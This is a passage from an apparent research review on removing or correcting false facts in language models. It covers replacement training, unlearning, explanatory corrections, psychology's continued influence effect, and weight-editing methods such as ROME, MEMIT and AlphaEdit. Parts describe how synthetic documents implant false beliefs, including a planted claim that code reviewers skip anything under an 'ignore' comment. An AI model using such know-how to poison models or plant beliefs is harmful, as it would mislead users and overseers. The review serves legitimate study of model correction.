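The models' yes-or-no answers had become almost unrelated to the right ones. The models said "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was right and to 49.0% of those where it was wrong. On the questions where Paris and Berlin fall in the same group, they were right 39.1% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the corrected models that had begun with truthful training. These questions have the same right answer whichever city the model takes for the capital, so a lingering belief in the false capital would not explain the low score.

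The answers may still contain a trace of the falsehood. If the models were right on 39% of the questions that don't separate the two cities and on about half of all questions, they must have been right on about 59% of those that do. The correction may have taught the model to reject any group that included Berlin, the false capital. This would produce the pattern if Berlin pushed the model towards "false" more strongly than the true capital pushed it towards "true". Tian and Rizoiu didn't test this, and with three runs the pattern could be an accident.

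The result is therefore better described as damage to the model's ability to answer this kind of question than as continued use of the false fact. The damage depends on the model's history, since the same correction left the truthfully trained models able to play. A corrected model of this kind is therefore not equivalent to one that never learned the falsehood, but the result is weak evidence that a replaced falsehood still influences the model's decisions.

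#### False statements beside true ones

The damage was much milder when the original false training had added false statements to the true ones instead of replacing them. This is probably more common, since few false claims replace every true statement in a training collection. After correction, both kinds of model preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons. Game accuracy in the falsely trained models fell from 88.8% to 82.7%, and the contrast with replay had no consistent direction, ranging from −3.6 to +30.9 points.

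Correction had not removed the falsehood, however. The corrected models preferred the true capital by a median margin of about 5 in log-probability, compared with 13 to 17 in corrected models that had never been trained on the false one. When the researchers told the models to use the false capital, those previously trained on it did so on 125 of 165 boards, and the others did so on 72. If correction had removed the falsehood, the two groups should have behaved alike. This is better evidence of suppression than the collapse in the main study, because the models could still play and the remaining effect concerned the false capital itself.

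A small pilot with one of these corrected models suggests that its remaining errors came from failing to recall the capital, not from difficulty with the game. The model picked correctly on 43 of 55 boards without help, on all 55 when the prompt stated the true capital, and on 44 when the prompt stated an irrelevant fact.

#### How far the result reaches

The evidence for the collapse comes from one small model, one kind of fact and three runs. Tian and Rizoiu had planned nine combinations, crossing three models with capitals, atomic numbers and the postal abbreviations of American states. In six of these, the original models weren't good enough at the game, so the researchers stopped before any false training. In two others, at least one control model with a truthful-only training history fell below the required 80% after the correction, so the extra training alone could have caused the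 losses. Qwen with capitals was the only combination whose controls all met the requirement.

Separate tests in larger models had the same problem. Llama 3.1 8B gave an invalid reply to all 768 decision prompts after correction, but it also failed when its whole history was truthful. The researchers didn't train any model on a different false capital at the correction stage, so nobody knows whether it mattered that the new capital was true. The rotation may also matter, because correcting all eleven countries' capitals at once requires the model to detach each city from one country and attach it to another, which could disrupt more than correcting a single error would.

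### A corrected number inside an uncorrected story

A capital's name is a single word, but most false claims have several parts, and a correction may replace only some of them. Tian and Rizoiu studied this with a rumour from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police said that 183 people had faced some kind of legal action over fires, and that 24 of them had been charged with lighting fires deliberately.

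The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B on the false posts, on corrected versions of them or on neutral text. The copies trained on the corrected versions had not first been trained on the false posts, so this part of the work concerns learning a new claim rather than removing an old one. Each condition had three runs and twelve prompts for summaries, opinions and briefings. Ten of the prompts didn't mention arson.

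Of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, 15 contained the claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 after training on the corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number of arrests as 183, and others gave 13 or 133. A search for 183 would therefore have missed more than half of the false accounts.

To find out which part of the posts taught the story, they wrote passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately.

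| Passages in training | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0% | 0% |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 58% | 0% |
| 183 people charged | 0% | 42% |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 67% | 42% |

The second row shows that the model still learns the story if a careless correction replaces 183 with 24 but leaves the word "arrested" in place. These percentages come from only twelve answers per row, but two annotators who didn't know the training condition agreed on every label, and the wording had the same effect in every run.

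The number 183 also became less common in replies while decisions that depended on the count got worse. When the researchers asked how many people were charged, the models trained on the false posts answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies early in training and in 3 of 48 at the end. The researchers compared each reply with two thresholds, 50 and 100, which are both above the true figure of 24. Of the 22 early replies of 183, 15 had changed to 133, which is still above both thresholds, and the total of wrong outcomes rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Some of these errors were unrelated to the posts, since neutral training gave 68 wrong outcomes, also often through 133, and even the corrected posts gave 48. No final model in any condition reported 24, so training on the right number hadn't taught it to the model. The final decisions are therefore a poor test of whether a model uses a replacement fact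 that it has successfully learned.

### When the true fact is still there

Training on the true fact isn't always necessary, because a model can learn a falsehood without losing the true fact. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (*RESTOR*, 2024) tested whether unlearning could bring the true facts back without showing them to the model. They took 1,051 facts about 50 well-known people and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages with false versions of many of them. Some sets of passages also included true facts about other subjects. After training a model on a set, they applied unlearning methods to the same passages and asked the model for the original facts.

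The untouched model answered 65.8% of the questions correctly. The table shows how far each method got back towards that figure. (KL, named after a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other text.)

| True facts about other subjects, per false fact | After false training | Gradient ascent | KL | NPO |
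|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5% | 49.3% | 62.1% | 63.1% |
| 1 | 50.7% | 42.2% | 45.2% | 64.9% |
| 5 | 44.5% | 38.0% | 44.7% | 63.9% |

NPO recovered nearly all the true facts, although its training text stated none of them, so they must have stayed in the weights. Gradient ascent also made the false answers less likely, but other plausible wrong answers became more likely instead of the true ones.

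Rezaei and colleagues restricted both the false training and the unlearning to the same small set of added weights. This favoured recovery, because unlearning had a good chance of reversing what the false training had done. Nobody would know which weights to reverse if the origin of the error were unknown.

After a different kind of false training, these methods recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. The researchers replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with those of five famous people, so that "Nelson Mandela" might appear wherever the original had "John". Accuracy on facts about the five dropped from 67.3% to 30.9%. NPO raised it only to 31.2% and gradient ascent to 32.4%, while KL lowered it to 28.4%. These passages gave Mandela many scattered details from other people's lives instead of one wrong birthplace. The true facts may have been erased, or they may have still been in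 the model but not recoverable by these methods. Training on the true facts in place of the false ones would at least supply them, but the researchers didn't try this because they wanted to know what unlearning could do without access to the truth.

The recoveries with NPO suggest that replacement training on an implanted fact could also succeed just by uncovering the older fact, so success there is weak evidence that the method would correct an error learned in pretraining.

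### Replacing the premise as well as the answer

Training can also combine unlearning with replacement by suppressing a false belief while strengthening a true one. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, applied this to the premises behind a model's wrong answers.

One of their questions asks which of four animals has the best camouflage in the Sahara. The model chose the gyrfalcon, an Arctic bird, over the horned viper. They prompted it to fill in the fact that would lead to its answer, and got a statement that the gyrfalcon is common in the Middle East and blends into the Sahara's sand. Their search favours text b with a high value of

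P(b | question) · P(answer | question, b)

so the premise has to be something the model would plausibly write and also has to make the answer likely. They find a premise for the right answer in the same way. Training then maximises

L(wrong answer, false premise) − λ · L(right answer, true premise)

where L is the ordinary loss and λ is 0.5. The first term is gradient ascent on the error, and the second is ordinary training on its replacement.

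The comparisons used the same objective on the answers alone and on passages from the training data that seemed to have influenced each answer. The table gives the accuracy of OLMo 7B on questions left out of this training.

| Question set | Original model | Answers only | Training passages | Premises and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.9% | 39.6% | 42.9% | 46.2% |
| SciQ | 68.9% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 71.4% |
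| OpenBookQA | 71.7% | 65.8% | 69.6% | 75.4% |

Replacing answers alone and replacing premises both brought OLMo to roughly 90% correct on the training questions that the original model had got wrong, so a test limited to those questions would have rated the two methods about equally. On new questions, replacing answers made the model worse than it had been, while replacing premises made it better by 2 to 4 points. Both results held for all three models on all three question sets.

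Part of the improvement may come from the extra text, since a premise gives the model more to learn from than a one-word answer. Niwa and colleagues always suppressed the false premises and strengthened the true ones together, so their results don't show how much the true premises contributed alone. Nobody checked by hand whether the premises plausibly explained the errors, and a model's explanation of an answer may not be what produced it. New questions are a better test than the corrected ones of whether the model uses the true premises, but they still test only question answering. The researchers didn't try to recover the false premises afterwards.

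### How many true statements it takes

Corrected training data will often still contain the error in places. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on true and false statements about 52 well-known facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest animal. They varied the share of false statements from 10% to 100%.

| False statements in training | Answers that gave the false version |
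|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55% |

Another 25 to 35% of answers matched neither version in most conditions. (The abstract groups 50% with the last row, but the detailed results don't.) When true and false statements were equal in number, the models gave the true version only a little more often than the false one, even though they had known the true one from pretraining. False answers were rare only when true statements outnumbered false ones nine to one.

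All of these models started with the true fact and were trained on both versions together, so the experiment tests how models learn a false claim. If a model started with the false claim, that claim would have the head start, and true statements might have to outnumber false ones by more. The training text also covered only these facts, which may make the models unusually easy to change.

Churina and colleagues report partly reversing the change by copying activations from a model without the false training into the falsely trained one. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. It is weak evidence that the falsely trained model still had the fact, because the copied activations may have brought the answer in from the other model. The copying worked best in the late layers, where the activations already largely determine the answer.

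The models trained on false statements also lost other abilities. Early in training, one generated the explanation that helium has the atomic number 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus". Later, models often still gave the false answer, but their output no longer included an explanation and became repetitive or fragmentary. Scores on a test of commonsense reasoning also fell sharply, and by far more than after similar training without false statements.

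A true correction could also have side effects if the model has firmly learned the error. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on false claims that contradict what it has learned can induce misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developers intended. It argues that a model can't distinguish a true update from a false one if both contradict what it has learned. If a model has firmly learned that cakes bake at 450°F, training it on the sentence "Cakes bake at 350°F" could therefore have the same effect. The paper's experiments used false outcomes, so this is still a prediction for true corrections.

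## Adding the reason why the fact is wrong

A replacement correction gives the true fact but not the reason the false one is wrong. An explanatory correction adds that reason, for example that a cake baked at 450°F burns on the outside before the middle sets. The hypothesis that adding a reason should help comes from psychology, where many experiments have found that people keep using a claim after accepting that it is false.

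### Retracted claims in people

Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect* describes the usual experiment. Participants read 10 to 15 short statements about an unfolding event. An early statement suggests a cause and a later one withdraws it. Participants then answer open questions about what happened.

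In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had participants read about a warehouse fire that seemed to have started in carelessly stored flammable material, and then a correction that there was no such material. Participants who read the correction immediately after the false statement drew as many conclusions from that statement as those who read it later. This is evidence against the theory that people mainly have trouble undoing conclusions they have already drawn, because an immediate correction leaves little time to draw any. Giving a different cause for the fire was more useful, and could reduce the influence of the false statement if the new cause took over the same causal role.

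Questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?" don't mention the flammable material, so they resemble a test of downstream use. When asked separately, most participants remember the correction.

Later work supports a weaker version of the result. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* cites two meta-analyses (studies that pool many experiments) to support including an alternative explanation in a correction. It also notes that Johnson and Seifert's alternative eliminated the effect entirely, a result that later experiments have seldom reproduced. *Debunking health myths on the internet* summarises a meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky, which found that corrections on average leave some of the misinformation's influence in place. The best-supported explanation there is that people build a mental model of the event. A bare denial removes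 the cause from that model, and people seem to prefer a discredited cause to none.

Explaining how a mistake arose is different from giving an alternative cause, and the evidence that it helps is poor. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, showed 365 people the warehouse story as a series of tweets. One group got no correction and another got a bare correction. Two more groups got the correction with an explanation, either that the source of the false statement had made an honest mistake or that the source had lied. People without a correction referred to the false cause 2.9 times as often as people given the bare correction, 3.3 times as often as those told of the mistake, and 2.8 times as often as those told of the lie, so neither explanation clearly helped. About a quarter of each corrected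 group remembered the correction and still used the false cause at least once.

The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Its results are consistent with the honest-mistake explanation producing anywhere from 44% fewer to 32% more references to the false cause than the bare correction. A second experiment, with 158 people, two stories and messages of roughly equal length, also found no benefit, but it had only about 20 people in each group.

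Other reviews disagree about whether detail helps. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that debunking works best with a detailed reason why the claim is wrong. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites a meta-analysis in which more detailed debunking was associated with stronger persistence of the false claim. Both findings could be true if researchers tend to write their longest rebuttals for the most stubborn claims. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports that long refutations appear to work better than short ones, so a reason may help partly because it makes the correction longer.

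### Why the analogy may fail

The participants in these experiments read a story and its correction in one sitting, then answer from memory a few minutes later. The closest equivalent is a model with both texts in its prompt. When someone tests a model after fine-tuning, the correction is no longer in its prompt.

An explanation of why a claim is false usually repeats the claim several times, and this repetition may also have opposite effects on people and language models. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, people relied less on a retracted cause when the correction reminded them of it, apparently because the reminder made it easier to notice that the two conflicted. In fine-tuning, the model is trained to predict the reminder too, which can make the false claim more likely, as the toy calculations showed.

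A language model also has no real counterpart to the gap in a person's mental model. When training makes one answer less likely, another takes its place, and it may be a paraphrase of the old claim, as in the gradient ascent example. This is a good argument for supplying the true fact, but not for adding a reason why the old claim is wrong.

### What an explanation adds to the training text

A correction that explains why a fact is wrong can contain several things that a bare denial doesn't, and these could affect downstream use differently. The table's sentences about bread and oven seals are made up.

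| Addition | Example | Possible effect on downstream use |
|---|---|---|
| The true fact | "Cakes bake at 350°F." | Gives the model another figure to put into an oven program |
| Evidence against the false fact | "At 450°F the crust burns before the middle sets." | Lets the model reject 450 if it reasons about the temperature first |
| How the error arose | "A recipe site copied the temperature for bread." | Links 450 to bread, but few tasks raise the question of where the figure came from |
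| Changed consequences | "At 350°F the oven's seals last ten years." | Gives the model a step it needs for a maintenance budget |
| More varied text | The same correction in a recipe, a manual and a news report | Makes it less likely that the model learns the correction for only one kind of text |

Evidence against the false fact may help less than it seems to. Fine-tuning on the sentence about the crust makes "burns" more likely after "At 450°F the crust". It may not make "450" less likely in an oven program, where the model has to choose the number before the crust is mentioned. A model that writes out its reasoning has a better chance of using the evidence, because it can propose 450, note that the crust would burn, and choose another temperature. But Slocum and colleagues found that models rarely switched positions partway through their reasoning.

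Variety, on the other hand, could help a great deal even if the text contains no reason at all. Suppose that the log-odds of 450 over 350 are s + a in each kind of text, where s is common to all of them and each kind has its own a. At the start s = 4 and every a is 0, so the model prefers 450 with a probability of 98% everywhere. Now train it on the true fact in K kinds of text, in equal amounts. Each example pushes s and one of the a's down equally, so s falls K times as far as any single a. When 450 is down to 10% in the kinds of text used for training, s has fallen by

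6.2 · K / (K + 1)

and in a new kind of text, where a is still 0, the probability of 450 is σ(4 − 6.2 · K / (K + 1)).

| Kinds of text in training | 450 in those kinds | 450 in a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 71% |
| 2 | 10% | 47% |
| 4 | 10% | 28% |
| 10 | 10% | 16% |

These numbers are illustrative, and real kinds of text overlap more. But they show why it would be unfair to compare a one-line denial with pages of varied explanation, since the explanation could do much better even if the model learned nothing from the reason.

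### An expert's rebuttal at the top of a document

No published study appears to have compared how models use a claim after fine-tuning on bare denials and after fine-tuning on explanations of the same length. The closest is an informal experiment posted online in 2026. It tested whether a notice stops a model from learning a new claim, so it doesn't show whether an explanation can remove one the model already knows.

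The author fine-tuned a model on documents containing a false claim and varied the framing. Stating flatly that the document was false did little to reduce the model's belief in the claim. Attributing the document to a known fiction writer reduced belief considerably, as did having a credible expert call the claim false in a notice of roughly the same length. The author attributed the difference to pretraining, where a model sees plenty of fiction and expert rebuttals but few documents that open by declaring themselves false. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the finding that an instruction to pretend protected models better than a warning did.

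However, the experiment used only one claim. A reader objected that it couldn't distinguish a model that had learned to heed denials from one that had only learned to disbelieve this claim. The author agreed that differences in phrasing, or disbelief in the claim itself, largely explained the result. Almost any mention of athletics or medals, the subject of the claim, made a significant difference, and the effect was hard to reproduce with blanket denials. So the expert's notice may have worked because it named the thing that was false. The result is almost no evidence that reasons help, but it suggests that a fair comparison should make the bare denial as specific as the explanation.

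### Editing a fact together with its cause

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide better-controlled evidence in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, although most of their experiments replace true facts with false ones. They noticed that edited models often give the new answer and then contradict it. After an edit that changed cricket's country of origin from England to Australia, one model replied that cricket was created in Australia, then explained at length that it was actually created in England.

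They measured how often this happens with questions about the fact and with a harder prompt, which names both answers and asks the model to describe the subject before or after choosing. An edit counts as self-refuting if any of the model's replies asserts the new answer, then explicitly denies it and doesn't return to it. They excluded edits whose new answer the model never stated.

#### A reason in the prompt

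In one test, the researchers used Qwen2.5 7B without further training. They began its reply with "The answer is" and the false answer, then let it continue. The model contradicted that opening in 95.6% of cases, but in only 6.6% when the prompt included a news article explaining the change.

Li and colleagues take the 95.6% as proof that inserting isolated facts is inherently flawed. A simpler reading is that the model still contained the true answer and corrected a false sentence at the start of its reply, which is what most users would want. The fall to 6.6% shows that a model will answer in line with a detailed article in its prompt, but it is little evidence of what training on such an article does to the weights.

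The article also contains much more than a cause. It combines a replacement, a denial, evidence, an account of how the error arose, and a few hundred words of detail. DeepSeek-V3 wrote each article to establish the new answer as the current fact, replace the old answer, and invent a plausible reason for the change. A second check rejected articles that didn't explicitly call the old answer wrong or outdated. In one article, an archivist finds lost tapes proving that ABBA, not U2, recorded the album *The Unforgettable Fire*.

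#### A reason in the weights

Li and colleagues then trained models to answer as if they had read the article. The teacher is the original model with the article in its prompt, and the student is a copy given only the question.

1. The teacher writes several lines of reasoning for each question, and the researchers keep the one that makes the new answer most likely.
2. They fine-tune the student on that reasoning and the answer.
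3. The student writes its own replies, and training pulls its prediction for every token towards the teacher's.

The loss in the last step is

loss = Σ KL( teacher(next token | article, question, reply so far) ‖ student(next token | question, reply so far) )

where KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Because the student practises on its own replies, it also learns how to continue after it has stated the new answer, which is where the edited models tended to go wrong.

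The researchers repeated the whole procedure without the article to test its contribution. The table shows accuracy on questions that combine the new fact with one other fact, such as "What is the capital of the country where cricket began?"

| Model | Training | Combined questions correct | New answers taken back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | without the article | 14.8% | 22.7% |
| | with the article | 67.0% | 6.5% |
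| Qwen2.5 7B | without the article | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| | with the article | 75.3% | 5.8% |

This is the best available evidence that an explanatory correction can improve the use of a new fact. The combined questions never state the fact, and the article made a large difference in one model and a modest one in the other. But removing the article removes the denial, the reason and the supporting detail together. A control article of the same length that asserted the new answer without giving a cause would have separated their effects.

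When asked "Why?", the trained Qwen model gave the intended reason for 83 to 87% of its successful edits, and Llama did so for 66 to 77%. So the models learned the reasons, but this doesn't show that the reasons produced the better answers.

Some comparisons in the same work suggest that the reasons may not be necessary. CaKE, another editing method, trains on extra examples in which the new fact is a step in a longer question. When Li and colleagues gave their own method similar examples, it beat CaKE on Llama, but on Qwen CaKE got 81 to 88% of the combined questions right and their method got 75 to 84%. But the Qwen model edited with CaKE took back 29 to 45% of its new answers, and after 90 simultaneous edits its MMLU score fell from 72% to 39%.

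The causal method's advantage was also small on real changes, such as Humza Yousaf succeeding Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister. Plain fine-tuning with a small set of added weights came within 4 points of it in three of four comparisons and beat it by 9 points in the fourth. Many of these changes were probably in the models' pretraining data, which left less for the models to learn from any method. The causal method still had far fewer self-refutations (0.5%, compared with 16 to 22%).

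The reasons were invented, so any help they gave didn't come from their being true. A true reason for correcting a false claim might work better, since it would agree with other things the model knows. But an explanation also encourages the model to retain the old claim. When asked about the album, a trained model answered that ABBA had made the recordings, "not U2 as previously believed". It had replaced the old fact but kept it as history. Li and colleagues didn't test how easily further training would bring the old answer back.

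### Made-up reasons for forgetting

*UnStar* (Sinha, Mandal and Kankanhalli, 2024), an older unlearning method, also pairs a new answer with an invented reason. To make a model forget that Harry Potter studied at Hogwarts, for instance, the researchers have it paraphrase a question about where he studied and produce wrong answers, such as Ilvermorny. If the model still answers a paraphrase correctly, they ask it to justify the wrong answer. It might write that Harry went to Ilvermorny because it was the premier wizarding school in North America. They then fine-tune the model on the question, the wrong answer and the justification together, and move on to harder paraphrases if necessary.

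A separate filter discards wrong answers that are too close to the truth. If the model is supposed to forget that the historian Benedetto Varchi was Italian, the filter should discard "No, Varchi was from Italy."

Sinha and colleagues designed the justification to reverse the old association, which it could do by tying the new answer to other facts about the subject. But the procedure treats a question as forgotten once the model's answer no longer matches the original. A model that has learned to answer Ilvermorny would pass even if it still placed Harry at Hogwarts whenever it wrote a story about him. UnStar is an early example of training on reasons, but it provides only weak evidence that such training removes the original fact.

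### Which features of a document matter

Slocum and colleagues varied the synthetic documents they used to implant false claims, though they didn't test explanations of errors either. They started with deliberately poor documents, which contradicted the intended story in places, supported it only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude revise the documents with one aim at a time. Making the documents more consistent with the story or more direct in stating it increased belief substantially, while making them more realistic mattered much less.

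This favours corrections that state the true fact plainly and consistently. A long explanation can be less direct and less consistent. For example, an article that spends several paragraphs on why people believed the temperature was 450°F before it gives 350°F is less direct than a recipe with the right temperature. A model may also treat such an article as inconsistent, but that is a guess, because the contradictions in the original experiment were errors in the documents, not reports of a mistaken view.

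One comparison did control for length. Slocum and colleagues generated plain expository passages that reinforced the false claim directly, without presenting them as news articles, manuals or other documents. These passages were shorter, so they generated more of them to match the number of tokens. The ordinary synthetic documents still implanted the claim better, so plain explanation is not the best format for teaching a model a fact. The reason could be the variety of the documents, which the researchers had found to help mainly with indirect questions.

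Repeating documents could partly make up for having fewer distinct ones. The researchers kept the number of training steps fixed, cut the number of distinct documents and repeated the remaining ones more often. This reduced belief in plausible claims only slightly. For the implausible claim that reviewers skip code under an "ignore" comment, belief on open questions fell from 80% with 40,000 documents to 50% with 2,000. A correction may be just as implausible to a model that has firmly learned the error, so people writing corrections might need more distinct texts for the errors that matter most.

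Replacing technical language with everyday words also lowered belief on some tests, though the revision made the documents more generic in other ways. These experiments all taught models a false claim. Nobody has repeated them with corrections, where the model starts with the error and the new text is true.

### Training a habit of correcting premises

Some fine-tuning looks like explanatory correction but has a different aim. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models mathematics questions along with plausible but wrong equations, as a confused student might. They scored each model on questions it had solved without the equations. GPT-4o mini answered 98.0% of these questions correctly when asked them again unchanged, and 85.6% with the wrong equations added. Instructing it to correct errors raised the second figure to 88.2%.

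They then fine-tuned the model on 1,054 examples in which the first step of the reasoning corrects the wrong equation.

| GPT-4o mini | No wrong equations | Wrong equations in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.03% | 85.64% |
| With an instruction to correct errors | 96.13% | 88.21% |
| After fine-tuning | 95.31% | 95.11% |
| After fine-tuning, with the instruction | 95.71% | 95.68% |

The fine-tuned model tried to correct the equations every time, up from 9% of the time before fine-tuning. With the instruction added, about 80% of its corrections were right. Its score fell by 2 to 3 points on questions with nothing to correct.

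This training taught the model a habit of checking what a user tells it. It removed no false fact, because the wrong equations were in the prompts and the model had already shown that it could solve the questions. The habit might help a model catch a user's mistaken 450°F, but if the 450°F is in the model's own weights, the same habit could lead it to "correct" a user who rightly says 350°F.

Feng and colleagues wrote the first reasoning step themselves for smaller Llama models. An accurate correction roughly doubled the 11B model's accuracy on questions with wrong equations, while an incorrect one, or none, helped much less. In *From Architecture to Output*, by contrast, replacing an initial error with another wrong fact worked about as well as replacing it with the truth. The difference isn't surprising, since later steps in a calculation depend on the exact equation, but it is a reason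 to test corrections on tasks where the true value changes the result.

### An experiment that would isolate the reason

A factorial experiment could settle most of this. It varies several ingredients independently and tries every combination. Here the ingredients would be a denial (D), the true fact (T) and a reason (R), each present or absent, which makes eight kinds of training document. For the cake, they could be:

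- D: "Cakes do not bake at 450°F."
- T: "Cakes bake at 350°F."
- R: "At 450°F the crust burns before the middle sets."

The reason must not reveal the true figure, or it would supply T as well. Every document should have the same length and mix of formats, with neutral text about baking in place of any missing component. The number 450 should also appear equally often in all of them, since mentioning it may make the model more likely to give it as an answer. The neutral text could mention that some breads bake at 450°F.

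Each combination needs its own models, trained from several random starts. If one model were trained on denials for some claims and reasons for others, a general tendency to deny could spread from one group to the other. Because of this risk, the training should also include claims the model has to affirm.

The outcome is how often the model uses the false fact in tasks that mention neither temperature. With D, T and R equal to 1 when the ingredient is present and 0 otherwise, the analysis would fit

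log-odds(false use) = c + b₁D + b₂T + b₃R + b₄DT + b₅DR + b₆TR + b₇DTR

The sum b₃ + b₅ + b₆ + b₇ measures the effect of adding the reason to documents that already deny the false fact (D) and state the true one (T). A negative value means that the reason reduces use of the false fact. If b₃ is clearly negative but this sum is near zero, the reason helps only as a substitute for the other ingredients, and a replacement correction would work just as well.

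A ninth kind of document should contain D, T and a sham reason, such as "because most ovens have a glass door". If that works as well as the real reason, the benefit comes from the form of an explanation rather than its content. Later rounds could replace R with accounts of how the error arose or with consequences of the true fact. Consequences need particular care, because a document about oven seals would reveal the answer to a test about maintenance budgets. The test tasks should come from areas that none of the documents mention.

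Two or three vivid examples, or one claim about medals, would be too few for this experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false use from 30% to 20%, the experimenter would need about 290 independent answers for each kind of document. Ten tasks about the same claim aren't independent. If their results correlate at 0.3, they provide about as much information as 2.7 independent answers, so the experiment would need around 110 claims. Comparing the same claim across conditions would reduce that number somewhat.

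The claims should include errors from pretraining as well as implanted ones, because a model with an implanted error may still store an older fact. Testing the models on tasks of the same format, but about facts that the training did not target, would reveal the kind of damage that ruined the capital game. Running the retraining test on the corrected models could reveal claims that a correction had only suppressed.

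An experimenter could also use the same eight combinations to test whether a correction stops a model from learning a false claim in the first place. They would attach the combinations to documents that assert the claim, and start with models that have never seen it.

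## Fact-editing methods compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes whichever weights lower the loss on the training text. Fact-editing methods select a few weight matrices in advance and compute the change that makes the model give a new answer about a subject. Editing could in principle avoid the main weakness of denial training, because it acts where the model retrieves a fact rather than on how the model answers questions about it. In practice, edits have mostly changed the answer to one kind of question and transferred poorly to tasks that depend on the fact.

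### Where the model looks a fact up

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for a place to edit facts in GPT-2 XL, a small early model. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely, and restored the original activations one at a time to see which ones made "Seattle" likely again.

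Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, rather than from attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject once the model has processed its name. They conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact, so a method that edits a single layer would be using one of several possible locations.

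### One edit, step by step

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one weight matrix W in such a layer as a store of keys and values. If k is the key for a subject, the layer looks up

W k = v

where v is a list of numbers that carries what the model associates with the subject. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, ROME takes three steps.

1. It finds the key. The model reads about 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle", and ROME averages the layer's activations at the last token. The result is k*.
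2. It finds a value that produces the new answer. ROME searches for a vector v* that, used as the layer's output, makes the model predict "Paris" after "The Space Needle is located in the city of". A second term in the search penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
3. It writes the pair into the matrix:

new W = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − W k*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)

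Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ reduces the change in directions that many other subjects use. The change is "rank-one", meaning that it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

A small example with made-up numbers shows what C does. Suppose each key has two numbers and each value has one, with +1 for Seattle and −1 for Paris. The Space Needle and Pike Place Market are both in Seattle. Their keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and W is (1, 0.5), so both get +1. The smallest change to W that moves the Space Needle to −1 is to subtract 2 from its first number, but that also moves the market to −0.2, slightly on the Paris side. If C gives the market's key a large weight (C = I + 9kkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and k is the market's key), ROME's formula gives a new W of about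 (−1, 1.78). The Space Needle still moves to −1, but the market falls only to 0.82.

### Many facts at once

ROME writes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which handles roughly a hundred times as many edits as earlier methods. The main difference, according to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), is that ROME requires the new pair to fit exactly, while MEMIT accepts some error and minimises the total. With the new keys and values in matrices K₁ and V₁, and the keys of facts to preserve in K₀, the change is

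Δ = (V₁ − W K₁) K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

This makes new facts compete with old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, removed the competition by restricting the change to directions that the preserved keys don't use. They estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia, find the directions in which those keys have almost no extent, and build from them a projection matrix P with Δ P K₀ = 0. It follows that

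(W + ΔP) K₀ = W K₀

so the layer's output for the preserved keys stays the same whatever Δ is. In the small example, the only direction that the market's key doesn't use is (0.8, −0.6), and moving W along it to (−1, 2) changes the Space Needle alone.

| Update | Space Needle (target −1) | Pike Place Market (should stay at 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change, ignoring the market | −1 | −0.2 |
| ROME | −1 | 0.82 |
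| MEMIT, equal weight on both errors | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| MEMIT, ten times the weight on the new fact | −0.74 | 0.85 |
| Projection as in AlphaEdit | −1 | 1 |

The example leaves out AlphaEdit's penalty on large changes. The projection still allows the full edit here only because the two keys differ. If the Space Needle and the market had the same key, no projected change could move either of them.

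Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in sequence to Llama 3 8B, using false facts from a standard test set. The figures are percentages.

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it when the prompt is rephrased | Still right about similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3 | 67.8 | 46.6 |
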